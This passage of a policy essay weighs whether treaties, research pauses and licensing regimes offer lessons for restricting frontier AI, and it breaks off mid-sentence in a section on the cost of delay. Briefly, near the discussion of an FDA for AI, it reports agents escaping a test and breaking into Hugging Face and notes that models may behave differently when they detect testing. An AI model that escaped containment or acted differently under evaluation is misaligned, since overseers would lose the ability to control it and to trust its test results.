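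North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors caught North Korea quickly, but nobody managed to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. A negotiated freeze lasted from 1994 to 2002, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

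The case most like chip smuggling is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor for a European enrichment company, and Pakistan used them for its own bomb. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through front companies in several countries. American and British intelligence officers penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had bought a bomb design and many centrifuge parts but had barely begun to enrich uranium.

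### Did the treaty or the alliances do the work?

Free Beacon argues that this history shows the treaty failed. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the first five, and more may follow. It says that most American allies did not build their own because they expected the United States to defend them, and that Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. South Korea and Japan now doubt that support too, and an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want nuclear weapons.

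The count of four is a weak argument. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel probably had its first bomb in 1967, before the treaty existed. Only North Korea joined and then armed itself. The argument about alliances is stronger. South Korea abandoned a weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw support, and it ratified the treaty under the same pressure.

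Defenders of the treaty can point to Sweden and Switzerland, which both seriously studied building nuclear weapons, decided against it and joined the treaty without being American allies. They also argue that alliances and inspections support each other. An ally is more willing to stay unarmed if inspectors will warn it when its neighbour starts to build a bomb, and the United States can apply pressure only if it knows about a programme. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for the fact that governments uninterested in nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign, and still found that members were less likely to pursue the weapons. No statistical adjustment can fully capture what a government secretly wanted, but the result is some evidence that the treaty itself helped to limit the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

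Free Beacon adds that Washington cannot offer an equivalent guarantee for AI. It argues that cyberattacks are already common, so no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. This is a good objection to a treaty that takes away defensive tools, but it is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because a country that thinks nobody could control such a system has its own reason not to build one.

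### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which officially did civilian research on medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

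The outside world got its first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Matthew Meselson of Harvard University and his colleagues then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been, and showed in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day. Proof therefore came 14 to 17 years after the treaty took effect, and depended on a leak, a defector and the collapse of the Soviet government.

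Inspectors might not have found such a programme quickly either. After 1991, United Nations inspectors had far wider powers in Iraq than any treaty gives, but Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria looks much like one that makes vaccines, and it can fit into an ordinary building.

Most members seem to have complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they had little use for the weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, when his advisers judged that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were still working in secret, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on an inspection system. The United States rejected their draft in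 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. Opponents could raise both objections to inspections of AI data centres.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has a full inspection system. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. By July 2023 they had destroyed everything they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Members also declare certain civilian chemical plants, which inspectors visit. Chemical companies helped design those visits and mostly supported the treaty. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Military planners had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons than nuclear ones, since troops with masks and protective suits can often withstand a chemical attack.

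Inspectors can count the weapons a government declares far more easily than they can find the ones it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had carried away by the following summer. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete, and Syria amended it about 20 times over the following years. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and United Nations investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors got a cooperative government only after President Assad fell in December 2024, and they then said there were more than 100 suspected sites, far more than Assad had admitted.

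The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, much like the fifth step in MIRI's draft AI treaty. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria. Governments may fear that a search that finds nothing will embarrass them, or that the other side will demand one in return. The American and Chinese governments might be just as reluctant to demand inspections under an AI treaty.

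Treaties bind governments, so they can do little directly about a group such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. The cult released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people at the time, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but it probably would not have stopped the cult, because murder was already illegal in Japan. Police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound by the end of 1994 but did not raid it until two days after the subway attack.

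Aum had trained chemists, millions of dollars and its own chemical factory. But the factory never worked as planned, the sarin was impure, and the method of spreading it was crude. Aum's attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. So a determined group evaded every rule, but its lack of practical skill kept the death toll far below what it intended. This is reassuring only while such skill stays rare. The laboratory trial described earlier offers little reassurance about groups like Aum, because it tested novices rather than trained chemists.

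### The gas that should not have been there

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts the chemicals that destroy this ozone, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Countries had to end production of CFCs for such uses by 2010. According to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), the treaty has led to the phase-out of about 99% of the substances it controls.

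The best-documented evasion concerned CFC-11, a gas used to blow bubbles into foam. Countries had reported production close to zero since 2006, so scientists expected the gas's concentration in the air to fall faster and faster as less of it escaped from old foam and equipment. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that the fall had slowed after 2012.

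The reasoning starts from a simple balance:

change in the amount of gas = emissions − natural destruction

In their main calculation, a molecule of CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average. Without emissions, the concentration would therefore fall by about 1.7% a year. It fell by 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012, so new emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. From 2015 to 2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, which suggests that emissions were replacing about three-quarters.

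A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the fall, so Montzka and colleagues looked for other signs of new emissions. Most factories are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases, and the researchers used wind models to trace the polluted air back to eastern Asia. Simulations indicated that winds might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions.

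Using their simpler model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in the previous decade to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Old foam was an unlikely source, since it would have had to release its gas at twice the earlier rate. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to attribute at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. Air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. But the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already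 reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, and that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

Emissions then dropped by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, with a wide margin of error, so factories elsewhere may also have been involved. Chinese inspectors had found little illegal production compared with the amount estimated from air measurements, so publicity and the threat of raids may have closed more factories than the raids themselves.

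Others therefore took five or six years to discover the evasion and about another year to end most of it. The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023) reports that scientists had feared the ozone layer's recovery would be delayed by up to a decade if the emissions continued. A United Nations assessment later put the likely delay at one year. The delay could be a few years longer, because nobody knows how much of the illegal gas remains in building foam. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), written under the treaty, also warns that gaps in the monitoring network make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

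### A legal exemption did more damage

The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators exempted them because experts thought that well-run plants would leak only about 0.5% of what they made, and that production for this purpose would shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that the leaks are typically 3.6% and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

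They project that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 if the leaks continue at this rate, compared with 2066 if plants met the old 0.5% estimate. The lawful exemption may therefore delay that return by about seven years, and the illegal factories by about one. A badly drawn rule can matter more than rule-breaking, which is the concern of much of the AI debate. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, which officials could not lower, might fail in the same way.

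Nearly everyone else complied, partly because industry had substitutes for CFCs, so countries could keep their refrigerators. The protocol also restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it. Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal* describes the longer deadlines for developing countries and the fund, paid for by richer ones, that helps their factories switch to substitutes. At their 2026 meeting, members agreed to put $695 million into that fund for the next three years.

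Smaller-scale evasion continues. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports complaints of illegal and mislabelled refrigerants across Africa, and a proposal by African governments for better licensing and training for customs officers. Under the protocol, countries already license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. China's compliance looks better than the CFC-11 episode alone would suggest. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a lasting fall in emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas.

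### The four records side by side

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty restricts | Acquiring weapons, for all but five members | Developing, making or keeping weapons | Making, keeping or using weapons | Making and using listed chemicals, with exemptions |
| Who evaded | Iraq, Libya and North Korea; Khan's network as supplier | Soviet Union, Iraq | Syria; Aum Shinrikyo before the treaty took effect | Factories in eastern China and perhaps elsewhere |
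| Time to find out | Iraq about 10 years; North Korea months after inspectors arrived | 14 to 17 years for proof of the Soviet programme | Doubts about Syria within about a year; the full extent took over a decade | 5 or 6 years |
| What evasion achieved | One new nuclear-armed state | A large arsenal, with no confirmed use in war | Further attacks in Syria; 13 deaths in Tokyo | About a year's delay in ozone recovery |
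| Why most complied | Alliances, inspections, civilian technology | Little military use for the weapons | Limited military use, inspections, trade limits | Substitutes, money, trade limits |

There was cheating under every one of these treaties, but none became useless as a result. The large programme that stayed hidden longest violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the only one of these treaties without inspections or regular measurement. In North Korea and Syria, however, outsiders suspected or detected cheating early but could not stop it. Better verification of an AI treaty would therefore not help much against a government that is willing to be caught.

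### How far the comparison carries over to AI

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and the few companies that make them may be easier to watch than the world's uranium mines. However, the amount of uranium a bomb needs hardly changes, while Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount had fallen tenfold a year since 1970, inspectors would have had to look for a quarter of a gram by 1975.

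AI is also much easier to copy. Libya had a stolen design and crates of parts but still needed years of engineering, while someone who steals a trained model needs only the hardware to run it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related view from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, based on the atomic programmes of the 1940s. He expects that key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first bombs. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave safety research until the end, because a leading country would have little time for it then.

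The ozone case makes leaky rules look more effective than they may be for AI, because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year did limited harm, and stopping those emissions ended most of it. If the main danger of AI is fraud or minor hacking, some evasion is similarly tolerable. But a single uncontrollable superintelligence would be more like a single nuclear war, and a treaty that prevented 95% of attempts to build one might only delay it. Evasion may also be harder to detect. Wind carried illegal CFC-11 from Asian factories to Hawaii, but a training run releases no distinctive gas, so inspectors would depend on the chip records and informants discussed earlier.

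These treaties also required countries to give up less than a ban on frontier AI training would. Many members of the biological and chemical weapons conventions had little use for the weapons, and members of the ozone treaty could switch to substitute chemicals. AI companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from more capable models. Banning only one feared kind of system, such as superintelligence, would require them to give up less than banning all frontier training, provided that inspectors could distinguish the banned training from the rest.

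The Baruch Plan, the closest historical match to MIRI's treaty, never took effect. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946. Countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Beijing makes much the same complaint about Amodei's proposals, and the United States now leads in AI as it then led in atomic weapons.

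In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the same episode and found that radical plans for international control can quickly win broad support when people fear a technology enough, but that the support can be shallow and cynical. They also found that secrecy did harm and that technical experts had influence only when they understood politics. Some researchers still think the idea is worth reviving, and Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2024. The original plan's failure is some evidence that the leading country has to offer terms its rival can accept, but only weak evidence that every such plan must fail, since it was a single case at the start of the Cold War, with Stalin on the other side.

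### Counting what never happened

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. A weapon that nobody built leaves few traces, so it gets less attention than a broken treaty, which leads to news coverage and hearings. By common counts, about 30 countries have at least explored nuclear weapons and ten have built them, including South Africa, which dismantled its six. The other 20 or so stopped before building any, so a list of treaty violators would leave them out.

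Not all of those 20 are evidence that the treaty worked, because some lacked the money or lost interest before it existed. Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for the same reason. If 25 countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty and the alliances, the two together prevented 16 new nuclear powers, but Kennedy may have been too pessimistic.

The count also omits undiscovered evasion, which makes treaties look better than they are. In 1978, an analyst would probably have listed the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was secretly running a biological weapons program.

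## What research pauses and licences for medicines, genes and encryption show

The 2023 open letter on AI claimed that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies. Its examples included gain-of-function research, which gives germs new abilities, and changes to human genes that children would inherit. Treaties mainly bind governments, but these restrictions applied to scientists, companies and their customers, who are more like the people an AI licence would cover.

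### Seven months without gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species and grow the result, recombinant DNA, in bacteria. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an escaped strain might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the danger.

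About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, with some dissent, to replace the halt with graded safety rules. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, adopted their draft as interim rules the day the meeting ended. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the full guidelines of 1976. These set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4). Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH relaxed the rules in 1979, after several years without harm.

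*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that scientists universally observed the pause. Berg organised it, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's review for a federal bioethics commission, also found no known violations. It did find two violations of the later guidelines.

In the first, in 1977, two scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. One of them learned of the problem about four weeks before he confirmed that his experiment had worked. He destroyed the bacteria and started again with a certified carrier that was less safe than the uncertified one. A reporter made the incident public six months later.

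The second violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Going abroad did not protect him, because the American rules applied to material made with federal money and to the university's staff wherever they worked. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. An AI law could likewise constrain a company's employees abroad, provided they wanted to keep working in the United States.

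Scientists had several reasons to comply. Many believed the danger was real, and their own laboratory staff would have been the first to face it. They also feared that a scandal would lead to harsher laws from Congress, where members introduced at least a dozen bills. And NIH could withhold grants. Cook-Deegan says the few private laboratories followed the guidelines voluntarily, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled them to.

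The pause was also short, and scientists could expect to resume their work afterwards. Cook-Deegan thinks they would have broken the later rules more often if those rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar approach would work on disputes with strong economic self-interest or deep moral conflict. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that gene splicing already raised commercial hopes in 1974. But nobody had yet committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it, as AI companies have to data centres.

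### A pause on federal money

Flu scientists also voluntarily halted gain-of-function research for about a year from 2012, after two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government imposed its own pause. HHS, the federal health department, announced it would release no new money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

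NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. According to NIH's director in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the eventual count was 21, and ten of those later received exemptions. The pause lasted more than three years and therefore stopped about 11 projects for its full length.

The pause also had no legal force over anyone who didn't need new federal money. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government only encouraged scientists with projects already under way to stop, whoever funded them. A privately funded laboratory could carry on, and so could a foreign one supported by its own government. Cook-Deegan describes how earlier bans on federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation moved the work to private clinics, where the government had little power to supervise it.

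The definition caused trouble too. An NIH committee decided that coronavirus experiments at an American-funded laboratory in Wuhan fell outside the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses later made mice with certain human genes sicker, and critics say the pause should have stopped exactly this kind of work. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know makes that case in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Officials dispute the charge, and the dispute does not settle where COVID-19 came from. But a rule that depends on an experiment's expected results requires officials to predict them, and a licence based on an AI model's future abilities would require similar predictions.

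In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The Trump administration reinstated a pause in 2025, and this time NIH accepted no requests for exemptions. In July 2026, a new policy barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. Institutions that break it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

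*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told the site that the new policy could prove too loose or too strict because its wording is so vague. The US government cannot control privately funded work until Congress acts. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a pause on research grants would hardly affect them.

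### Three births and no known successors

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to create such children until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

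A scholar quoted in Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni da prihvate njegov* said the gene editing was not technically very difficult. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning but did not raise the alarm, and the public learned of it only when a journalist found his trial's registration. AI proposals that rely on whistleblowers could fail in the same way, although those scientists had no official channel like the one MIRI's draft treaty would create.

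A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, but this did not end his career. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, which relays an interview with the New York Times, says that the authorities have since taken his passport and that he now experiments on mice in Beijing. An unnamed sponsor pays for his large flat and a bodyguard, and he says a state-funded medical academy has offered him a job.

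No one else is known to have produced a child this way in the eight years since. A Russian biologist announced plans in 2019 and did not go through with them. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none explicitly allowed it. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease also have a legal alternative, because clinics can test embryos and implant an unaffected one.

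The restraint on starting pregnancies with edited embryos may not last. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups that were considering such pregnancies. One closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one founder promptly started another company. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the one-cell stage in the laboratory. Until recently there was little money in breaking this rule, so its record is weaker evidence of how it will fare against well-funded companies.

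### Encryption got out

The United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s they could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

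Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could get it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which Americans could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned them back into computers.

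Firms also found ways round the controls. Computerwoche reports that several moved their encryption research to countries such as Finland, Ireland and India, and that good foreign products made many of the restrictions meaningless. The US government tried a compromise called key escrow, in which an approved third party would hold a spare key for investigators. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* says the evidence against key escrow was overwhelming by 1997, though New America is a think tank that sides with the critics.

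The government gave way on encryption exports in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the plan the government announced in September 1999, which would let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The final rules followed in January 2000, and Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw them as a victory.

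The controls had some effect. Many companies sold one weak version everywhere instead of maintaining two, so ordinary customers, including Americans, went without strong encryption for longer. As the evasion argument predicts, criminals and foreign governments who cared enough could still download PGP. Some of the weakness outlasted the law. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could use to break into supposedly secure connections.

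Open-weight models are today's nearest equivalent to PGP, since export licensing can't undo publication. But Zimmermann wrote PGP on an ordinary computer, while a developer needs thousands of expensive chips to train a frontier model before anyone can copy it. The history of encryption is therefore strong evidence against controls on software that is already public, but much weaker evidence against controls on producing it.

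### Medicines before and after approval

Drug licensing has lasted much longer than any of these pauses. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law that required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. This led to a 1962 law that also requires companies to prove that their drugs work.

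Some of the benefits can be measured. An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence, so the United States saw few of the birth defects it caused. After 1962 the agency also reviewed older drugs that it had approved for safety alone. Of the 3,443 products it had dealt with by 1984, it found 1,051, about three in ten, ineffective.

Licensing also delays good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. New drugs became rarer in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. But American patients waited years for some medicines that British doctors were already prescribing.

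Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more, and reviews became considerably faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. An AI licensing office would also be short of reviewers from its first day. Fees from a few very rich developers could pay for the staff, but might make the office too eager to please them.

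Medicines have always been sold illegally as well as legally. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in poorer countries was substandard or fake, a figure that includes careless manufacture as well as crime. But illegal sellers mostly copy or counterfeit existing medicines. Developing a new drug takes years of trials with hospitals and patients, and a company that did this in secret could not sell the result to pharmacies or insurers. Licensing therefore controls the development of new drugs far better than the copying of old ones. Similarly, a licence for training AI models would do little to control models that people have downloaded.

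### Would an FDA for AI work?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered approval regulation, in which permission to sell a product depends on tests the developer must carry out. They found that it fits frontier AI badly in several respects, partly because the product is hard to define, the harm is deeply uncertain, and the risks spread.

A medicine is a fixed substance with a stated use and dose, but developers can update an AI model, which Guha and colleagues saw as a problem for licensing. Customers can also fine-tune the model, connect it to other software or give it more computing time to answer. Any of these changes might make it a new product.

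Drug trials also produce numbers that officials can use. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so a trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths suggests a risk of death below one in 1,000. The calculation works because future patients will resemble those in the trial. A thousand safe runs of an AI model are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody thought to test, or of how it will behave in use if it can detect when it is being tested.

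A stolen or published AI model can harm people who never used it, and no agency can recall every copy, whereas a bad medicine mainly harms those who take it and the FDA can withdraw it. Harm from a model can also begin before approval, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

These are good objections to a single decision before release, but drug regulators also control earlier testing. A company needs the FDA's clearance before it first tests an unapproved drug on people, and it normally starts with a small group. An AI regulator could require proof of containment before dangerous tests, then a limited release before a general one. The need for approval also gives companies a reason to produce evidence they would otherwise never collect. AI evaluators still lack reliable tests. A developer that couldn't sell a model without them would have a strong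 incentive to help invent some, but also an incentive to favour easy ones.

### The supplier who doesn't check

Gene-synthesis screening is the targeted control that comes up most often in debates about AI and biological weapons. Many suppliers of made-to-order DNA already screen, and members of an industry group follow a common procedure. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from those that screen.

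NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that US policy on DNA screening covers only federally funded science. A Senate bill of January 2026 would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it to other countries without a treaty.

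Tests have found gaps in the present system. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for material that careful screening should have stopped. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that common screening software often missed them. Updated software caught most of these proteins, but not all.

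Officials are trying to adapt. Under a new federal standard that applies from 13 October 2026, suppliers should look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screen and nine-tenths of those succeed, a random supplier would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time, and someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of getting the order filled at least once (1 − 0.72<sup>3</sup>).

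But the same person also has a 72% chance of alerting the first supplier. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep customers from learning which suppliers are lax. The deterrent works only if suppliers report suspicious orders and someone investigates. For now, screening is as vulnerable to evasion as a licence would be, so those who prefer targeted rules to licensing can't yet rely on it.

### Which conditions AI meets

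| Rule | Who had to comply | How visible was the activity? | What could they lose? | What could they do legally? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | A small scientific field | Scientists wanted to publish | Grants, reputation | Resume under safety rules within months | No known violations |
| Gain-of-function pause | About 20 federally funded projects | NIH saw the proposals | Federal money | Seek an exemption or study something else | Stopped about half; no hold on private work |
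| Opposition to heritable editing | Scientists and fertility clinics | Low until a birth | Career, liberty | Test embryos instead | One known violator |
| Encryption controls | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Little, for most users | Export weak encryption | Failed |
| Drug licensing | Companies that develop medicines | High | Access to the legal market | Apply for approval | Held for new drugs; copying continues |
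| DNA screening | Suppliers, mostly voluntarily | Low | Little so far | Sell to legitimate customers | Patchy |

The rules that worked applied to a limited number of people who needed something others could withhold, such as a grant or market access. Visibility mattered less than one might expect. He Jiankui's colleagues could have noticed his work, and the FBI could see PGP spreading, but nobody stopped either in time.

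Frontier training meets the first condition well, since the few companies that do it need chips, investors and legal customers. The incidents of 2026 showed that testing inside those companies is much harder to see than their data centres. People who run downloaded models meet almost none of the conditions and are more like PGP users.

Whether developers would have a legal alternative depends on how legislators write the rule. Berg's colleagues paused certain experiments for seven months and then had a way to continue. A licence with clear standards and a deadline for decisions would also give AI developers a way to continue legally. The data-centre moratorium would not, because its end depends on several laws that Congress may never pass. Companies with billions of dollars in idle equipment would have far more reason to evade the moratorium than biologists had to break the 1974 pause.

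## What slowing AI would cost, and whether targeted rules avoid the cost

Opponents of a pause expect it to leave equipment idle, delay AI's benefits, weaken safety research, become permanent and reduce competition in the industry. Supporters of targeted rules believe governments can control the worst risks and avoid most of these problems by letting useful work continue.

### What a year's delay costs in lives

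Brookings objected in 2023 that a moratorium would delay AI's help with drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and education. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause answers that it would slow only the training of new models, and that people would keep using existing ones.

That is a good answer for a pause on training, but not for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium on new data centres, because serving more users takes more of them. If the largest benefits will come from future models, any long pause delays those benefits.

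The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate what such a delay costs. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

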